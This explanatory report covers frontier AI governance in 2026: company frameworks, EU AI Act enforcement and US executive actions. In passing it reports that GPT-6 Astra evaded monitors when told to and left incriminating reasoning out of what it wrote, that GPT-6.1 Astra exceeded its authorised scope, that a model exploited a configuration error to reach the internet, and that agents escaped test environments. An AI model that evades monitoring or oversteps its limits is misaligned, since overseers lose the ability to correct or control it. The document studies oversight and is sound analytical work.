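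The card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relies on those monitors as a second defence if the model misbehaves. To base its release decision on residual risk, OpenAI had to weigh Astra's better behaviour against the weaker monitoring. It judged the combination acceptable, but did not give a risk estimate that outsiders could compare with a limit.

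### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reason was therefore the model's alignment, which is how far a model acts as its developers intend.

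GPT-6 Astra crossed the highest cyber threshold and went on sale within days. GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because of its conduct, for which the framework has no separate threshold. Conduct is covered only by the safeguards requirement that OpenAI show a model at High or Critical will not cause severe harm on its own. The more demanding judgement was therefore about residual risk, and a capability threshold can only ensure that someone makes that judgement.

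OpenAI described how it now makes such judgements on 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model passes through three stages, and needs a safety review to advance to the next:

- research, in which OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated systems without live internet access;
- internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work;
- external deployment, in which outsiders get access.

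These stage reviews are an internal permission requirement. The framework automatically covers internally used models only if they can act independently and substantially advance the state of the art, so the reviews cover internal models that don't meet those conditions.

OpenAI is vaguer about who carries out the reviews. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas under the framework the advisory group assesses every deployment that the rules cover. The word "may" allows a review by either the advisory group or the team that built the model, and a review by that team would be worth much less.

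OpenAI also stops work without waiting for a review. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has since built a control system that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds. This system limits damage after someone notices a problem, but it does not help staff decide whether to start a run.

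OpenAI has also added safety cases. In late September it called them "an aspirational north star" for its training and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November it had begun to use them. Inspectors can reject a British nuclear operator's safety case, but OpenAI both writes and accepts its own, so their value depends largely on whether outsiders can examine the evidence.

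### Four outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess parts of its work from inside the company. The table summarises the terms that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
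| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of the model at different points in the run, its activity and the monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests, relevant results and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The models' internal workings, through its own researchers at OpenAI |

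Apollo has the most detailed publication terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, with a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

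Apollo can publish an employee's claim, such as that managers ignored a warning, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. OpenAI could therefore keep such a claim out of the report but could not easily hide that it had withheld something. This is better than the arrangement for METR's October review of Anthropic, which Anthropic could have blocked without readers knowing.

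Transluce has only six weeks and cannot publicly disclose results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence release decisions. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work.

It is less clear what METR may publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is now examining, but a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on further negotiations.

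### The dispute over access

In September, after Anthropic promised to embed evaluators with the same access as employees, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In thezvi's view, the November agreements are welcome but do not fulfil that pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Nathan Calvin, also a critic of Anthropic, calls METR's assignment extremely narrow. OpenAI acknowledges that the assignment is less extensive than METR proposed.

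Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed make a more serious charge, that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside assessors had to negotiate small improvements in access after Altman had promised so much more, and writes that nobody had a good answer. The three worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and know how such a collaboration operates, though as former employees they may have a grievance.

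OpenAI replies that it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has not yet agreed on norms for embedded assessors. It describes the agreements as a first phase, and links them to the voluntary accord it and other companies signed at the White House in September, not to Altman's pledge. Security is a fair reason to keep an outsider away from, say, the files that contain a model, but a poor reason to leave out the question of whether OpenAI obeys its own framework, since an assessor could answer much of that from meeting records and test reports.

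The assessors' access, like that of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, does not depend on a model crossing a threshold. But the next Critical finding will not automatically bring in any of them, because under the framework OpenAI arranges outside testing only if it considers the testing warranted and suitable testers are available.

### The final decision

OpenAI's executives make the final decision on each model and can also change the rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews any proposed revision of the framework, but as with its other recommendations, leadership decides unless the board intervenes. Google and Anthropic can also rewrite their own thresholds, which weakens the promise to outsiders.

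*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the framework as "a living document" that OpenAI must update as it learns. Events partly support this. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold before it had a model anywhere near that level, and it learned from the Hugging Face incident that it needed to monitor models during training. Fixed rules would have been worse. The framework also limits how OpenAI can respond if a competitor releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards. OpenAI can relax its own safeguards only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

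OpenAI can also point to how its leaders have used their discretion. They accepted a two-week pause, then an 11-day halt, and gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. These are substantial sacrifices for a company racing its rivals, and they are better evidence of caution than anything in the framework. But they are little guide to what would happen if the executives wanted to proceed and the advisory group objected. OpenAI could make that conflict easier to detect by publishing the group's recommendation with each release. It could also strengthen the board's veto by requiring notice of every Critical finding a fixed number of days before a release.

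By early December OpenAI was proposing that leading developers, including its competitors, agree on shared capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report. This would keep a careful company from losing business to a careless one. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their models well enough. Astra had regressed on that measure. The proposal would work only if someone other than the developer judged what was good enough.

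## The European Union: reports, outside evaluators and the power to restrict a model

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI set their own capability thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them. In the European Union, they must also explain these decisions to a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to order safety measures or take a model off the European market. Companies do not need the Commission's agreement before releasing a model.

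### Two layers of thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission and take on the Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk. Each developer also defines risk tiers for its own models, mostly in terms of what the models can do, and these tiers help determine which safeguards a particular model needs.

The tiers come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety and security chapter sets out the procedure. The tiers resemble the capability thresholds in the 2024 GovAI proposal, and Markus Anderljung, one of the Code's vice-chairs, co-wrote that proposal.

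Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove their compliance in other ways. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed.

### From risk tier to model report

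A company that follows the Code takes five main steps:

1. It defines tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also forecasts when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far.
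2. It estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or with a rating such as "moderate".
3. It adds a safety margin, because the model may improve later, tests may understate its abilities and attackers may get round the safeguards.
4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may continue development, release or use only if the answer is yes.
5. It gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

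If the company finds a risk unacceptable, or expects to soon, it must reduce the risk before proceeding. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment and, where necessary, hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it. The company itself sets the limit on acceptable risk.

The company also chooses the size of the safety margin. Suppose two companies each accept at most a 10 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and each estimates the risk from its new model at 4 in 10,000. If the first company doubles its estimate as a safety margin, it gets 8 in 10,000 and may release the model. If the second triples its estimate, it gets 12 in 10,000, which is over the limit, so it may not release its model.

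The Model Report must justify the decision and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also contains the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by external evaluators. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it, so the AI Office should see evidence that the public does not see.

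The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office has little or no time to read it before release. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. For a release on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 March. Until then the AI Office would have an interim report with the company's reasons for proceeding, but not necessarily the full test results or the external evaluators' reports.

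Later events can reopen the assessment. A company must update its report if, for example, a serious incident undermines the case that the risk is acceptable. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. It also has to report serious incidents within these limits:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
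- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property.

### When outside evaluators are compulsory

Before a release, the Code requires external evaluation as well as the company's own tests. The evaluators must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management. They need adequate access, including to a version of the model with few safeguards where appropriate, and enough time, meaning at least 20 business days for most tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires outside testing only if OpenAI considers it warranted. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, gives two exceptions to the Code's rule.

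The first exception is for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The earlier "safe reference model" must have completed the Code's full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.

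This exception is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but a company could try to use it for a series of upgrades. Suppose the reference model scores 60 on a cyber test and each new version scores 2 points more than the last. If the company compares each version with the one before, every gain looks minor, but the tenth version scores 80. The Code makes this harder by requiring a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment. It does not specify whether a model that skipped external evaluation meets this requirement. Google's framework avoids the problem by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment.

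The second exception applies if the company searches early but cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not set the size of that allowance. A company could offer terms that few evaluators would accept and then report that it had found nobody suitable.

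A company's claim that it found no external evaluator would have been believable in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. It is less believable now. In July 2026 the AI Office held a workshop on the requirements for external evaluators with experts from 19 organisations, whom it had chosen partly for their experience in testing such models. The European Commission wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A public list of scores would make the company's claim easier to challenge, though the evaluators on the list might still be too busy.

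The public call and the suggested testing period together take 40 business days, or eight weeks. A company that starts looking for outside evaluators a month before release cannot fit in both, and the requirement to search early should prevent it from using its late start as an excuse.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the similarity exception applies. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. Anthropic, by comparison, could have blocked METR's October review altogether. The AI Office is now considering what rights evaluators should have when they work inside a company with employee-like access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks on what grounds a company might redact their reports and how long it might delay them.

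### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it meets the Code. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These disasters are much smaller than those in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI defines Tier 3, the highest tier for cyberattacks, in almost the same words as its Critical threshold, which describes models that can attack well-protected systems with little or no human help. GPT-6 Astra has therefore presumably reached Tier 3 as well.

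OpenAI starts with automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a tier, as it does under the Preparedness Framework. A low score on some of these tests can rule the tier out, but a high score does not prove the model has reached it. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attacks by expert testers, and makes "a holistic judgment". It treats one-time test results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. As a safety margin, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

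OpenAI releases a model that reaches Tier 3 if the residual risk is within "acceptable levels", considering how likely and how large the harm would be with its safeguards in place. It does not state what those levels are, so an outsider could not tell from the model's tier and all its test scores whether OpenAI should release it.

In several places the published framework demands less than the Code:

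| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's published framework |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluators | Compulsory unless an exception applies | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Six-monthly report | An update, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies | A decision on whether to update; no update if capabilities have not *materially* changed |
| Harmful manipulation | Measurable tiers | No tiers yet; OpenAI prefers to monitor use after release |
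| Highest cyber tier | Above what the model has reached | Tier 3, which Astra has presumably reached |

OpenAI may still be complying with the Code despite these differences. The AI Office receives the full framework, which may contain the missing tiers, and OpenAI can commission outside tests that it does not promise in the summary. But a reader of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI has met these requirements. The missing tier above Astra matters most, because without one OpenAI has no agreed point at which a more dangerous successor would need stronger safeguards.

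The company's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its models in the EU, and the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk there. The framework does not explicitly give them the power to approve or refuse a release.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The table shows how far the Commission appears to have used each power by early December 2026.

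| Power | What it allows | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Questions and demands for documents, with possible fines for misleading answers | Requests in August and November |
| Evaluate a model | The AI Office's own evaluation, for example if a company's answers are insufficient | None |
| Require measures | An order to reduce a risk | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Limits on a model's availability, or its removal from the market | None |
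| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could still be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. This is not a licensing system, because the company can sell the model while the AI Office studies the report and runs its own tests, unless the Commission intervenes. As with a veto, a shortage of staff at the regulator lets releases go ahead instead of delaying them.

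Intervening late may also be less effective. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, a power to recall is much weaker than a permission requirement.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. A separate set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

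Asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). OpenAI had reported this problem with Astra.

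Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the leading companies had all answered the August questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Code's reporting deadlines help little in such cases, because they start only when a company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The AI Office would need better monitoring by the companies, or its own sources, to hear of such incidents sooner.

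The two companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

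A formal case could depend on when the Act's duties begin. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests, not while customers were using them. But the Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemptions covered such tests, the Commission would have little power over a model at the stage when its developer knows least about it.

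### Are the rules too weak?

The most obvious weakness is that companies choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that they must at least choose beforehand, so they cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a release they already want. This is only partly convincing, because a company can update its framework and has five business days after confirming the update to show it to the AI Office. But it must explain the change, so the AI Office can see whether the company moved a tier shortly before a model would have reached it.

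A second complaint is that the Commission relies too much on what companies tell it. Three non-governmental organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results, and to follow up requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed.

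The AI Office can already ask for more samples from a company's tests or evaluate the model itself, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. A panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. What the office can do in practice depends on its staff. In July 2025 the Code's chairs and vice-chairs wrote that its AI safety unit should grow to 100 people and needed higher pay and faster hiring to compete for experts. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments.

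The four months of enforcement support both sides. The Commission got answers from every leading company it asked and followed up quickly on the incidents. But it has not publicly tested any company's claim with its own evaluation, so companies do not yet know how closely it will check their reports.

### Are they too burdensome?

The chairs also feared that the rules would apply to too many companies. They wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers of the most advanced models. Only a handful of models exceeded the compute threshold when the Act passed, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. Many of these models would be well behind the frontier, and their developers would have to do work designed for much more dangerous systems. The chairs proposed raising the threshold, adding criteria based on capabilities, and giving developers a quick way to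 show that the rules should not apply to their model.

The Code relaxes several requirements in such cases. Smaller companies can write less detailed reports. A developer does not have to apply the Code's security measures if its model is less capable than one anyone can already download. A developer that qualifies for the similarity exception does not have to obtain an external evaluation or publish a summary of its Model Report.

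The similarity exception helps established companies more than new ones. To use it, a developer needs enough information about the reference model to make the comparison. The Code assumes that developers have this information about their own earlier models, but a newcomer has no earlier models and usually lacks the information about a competitor's. It may therefore have to pay for external evaluation of a model that is less capable than one a large company released without external evaluation. The AI Office could reduce this problem by assessing some widely available models and letting newcomers use them for comparison.

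President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. The Act's duties also apply to European developers such as Mistral AI if their models pose systemic risk, but most frontier companies are American. Virkkunen says the Act gives companies legal certainty while protecting the public. That certainty is incomplete because the Commission has not yet shown when it would find a company's accepted level of risk too high.

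## The US government in 2026: notice, testing before release and one forced suspension

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. A few states require AI developers to send reports, and the federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements. But in June 2026 it used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain, against two of Anthropic's newest models. Both went offline for almost three weeks.

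### What triggers a report to a state

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table is based on a law firm's summary, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

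| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
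| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |

These duties depend on computation, revenue or an incident, not on an estimate of risk. Suppose that on 1 April a large developer's tests show that a model its staff already use could help novices make a biological weapon. This would not count as an incident, because nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or come to harm. If the company sent its last summary on 31 March, the state may not learn of the result until the end of June. Large developers must send a summary every quarter even if their models are harmless, but a developer with revenue of $400 million would not have to send one even after a test result like this.

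The law gives some force to the thresholds that companies set for themselves. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses risk thresholds, and it can be fined up to $1 million for a materially false statement about its compliance. That maximum is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company covered by this requirement. Employees who assess these risks can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger, which gives the state another way to learn about dangers. None of the law's six main obligations requires a developer to wait for the state's approval.

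New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A developer must undergo an annual audit even if it estimates that its risk is low, but it could build a dangerous model between audits.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It provides for a capability threshold, but only for cyber abilities. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

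1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, makes that determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
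4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The second step, read literally, has the director determine the threshold. Merve Hickok takes this step to include the final decision on whether each model crosses that threshold (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). On her reading, the government would make this decision, whereas Google, Anthropic and OpenAI make it for themselves under their own frameworks.

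Crossing the threshold does not oblige the developer to do anything. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can decline to submit its model, or release it after 30 days even if officials have not finished.

That disclaimer covers only powers that someone might read into that section, so it leaves the government's other powers, including export controls, unchanged. Another clause states that the order creates no right enforceable in court. A company therefore could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 60 days or treated two companies differently. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

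### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later a White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would use it. On 4 August officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to the arrangement. The administration did not plan to publish the framework (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

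The public therefore depends on leaks for details of the framework. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define the last two terms. Companies are to submit models nearly ready for launch, and officials from several parts of the administration review them. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but it also means the government first sees the model when a delay would cost the company most.

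During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", a restriction that reportedly goes further than the order. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, a company that volunteers for the review also restricts its internal use of the model, which few rules about release cover.

Models that anyone can download appear to be outside the framework. Some observers expect this to help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer hurdles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, since review before release matters most for models that developers cannot recall.

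In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. The administration had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and apparently still was in early December.

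### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mythos 5 was its most powerful model, and Fable 5 was built on it with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

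Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure that it complied with the directive, but CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not require a general suspension. Accounts that describe this as a government shutdown are therefore not quite accurate.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. A trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export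 controls of this kind.

Anthropic suggested the order might rest on a "misunderstanding". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute (DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)).

The restrictions ended in stages. On 27 June Anthropic announced that it could again offer Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the models went offline.

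Accounts also differ on what Anthropic gave in return. NDTV Profit reports that neither side detailed the technical changes behind the reversal. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic announced it would add new classifiers to block harmful cyber requests, give the government access to future models before release, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The public does not know which of these commitments Commerce demanded.

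Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The word "approve" fits a permission requirement. Commerce had in effect vetoed models that were already on sale, and Anthropic then needed its agreement to serve foreign customers again. The ban would have stayed in place if Commerce had done nothing further after 12 June.

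The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for criminals who are US citizens, and the new classifiers address the flaw itself and are a much milder remedy than a ban. Officials could have asked for urgent tests or a repair within days. Their best defence is that every day of testing would have left a powerful hacking tool available to foreign attackers. That defence depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the government has not published its evidence.

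The suspension was expensive for Anthropic, and critics argued that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. It also surprised the universities, hospitals and banks that build on such models. As De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, they learned that the government could cut off an important supplier without published criteria.

### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

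OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June, while Anthropic's two models were still under export controls. The government asked OpenAI to limit the first release to "a small group of trusted partners". The company complied, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit. De Mooy says the restriction lasted two weeks.

The government had not yet finished its framework, so the preview cannot have followed the framework's rules. No public document set out when the period began, what would justify an extension or what would happen at the end. De Mooy thinks companies probably complied with such requests because resisting would have been worse for them. She is inferring their motives, but the timing supports her, since OpenAI could see what had just happened to a competitor.

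| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | None published; a reported jailbreak prompted the directive | None published |
| Who decided | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Reasons | No detailed written support, according to Anthropic | None published |
| Appeal | No known appeal; Anthropic negotiated | No formal order to appeal against |
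| How it ended | Commerce lifted the controls | OpenAI widened access after about two weeks |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government has not published the directive, which makes it hard for outsiders to establish whether Anthropic had a legal right of appeal. According to De Mooy, the minimum rights that companies have elsewhere, including under ordinary export controls, include a written explanation, a specified way to get the restriction lifted and an appeal to another authority. OpenAI's position was weaker in one respect, because a company that agrees to an informal request has no decision to challenge, even if it agreed only because it feared an order.

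A bank regulator that wants to keep an insolvent bank open must repeatedly justify the delay in writing to a second agency. No similar requirement appears to have limited how long Commerce could keep Anthropic's models from foreigners or how long officials could ask OpenAI to wait.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It applies whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the four layers of control that the companies promised. On 3 December the companies met administration officials and set dates for these controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

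| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and problems get fixed | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee both sets of reports and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

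The last two layers could matter most because managers who want to release a model would no longer be the only people judging whether its controls work, and directors would hear about problems from someone outside the company. But the Accord does not define independence, specify what auditors must test or require anyone to publish their findings. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. If the auditor reports a serious fault, the committee should make sure managers fix it, but the Accord does not require the company to delay a release or inform the government in the meantime.

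The dates also mean a company may hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are in place. During that month, the auditor can check whether staff follow the company's procedures but has no agreed standard for judging whether those procedures are strict enough.

Two months after the signing, the main visible result was a timetable, apart from OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

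The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that falsely claimed to have completed an audit might therefore face legal trouble, although one that openly dropped its promise to do an audit probably would not.

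### Secret or published criteria

Classifying a benchmark helps prevent misuse. Hickok acknowledges that attackers who knew its contents could work out which methods of attack the government can and cannot detect. Developers who knew them could train a model on the test questions, so that its score no longer reflected its general ability, or weaken it on just those questions to stay below the threshold.

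A columnist at Semafor defends the secrecy on different grounds. He argues that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, so the review is mainly meant to give the government a head start in attacking and defending computer systems. A government has good reason to keep that advantage private. But if that is the purpose, the review is mainly an intelligence programme, and a company that passes it should not present the result as proof of safety.

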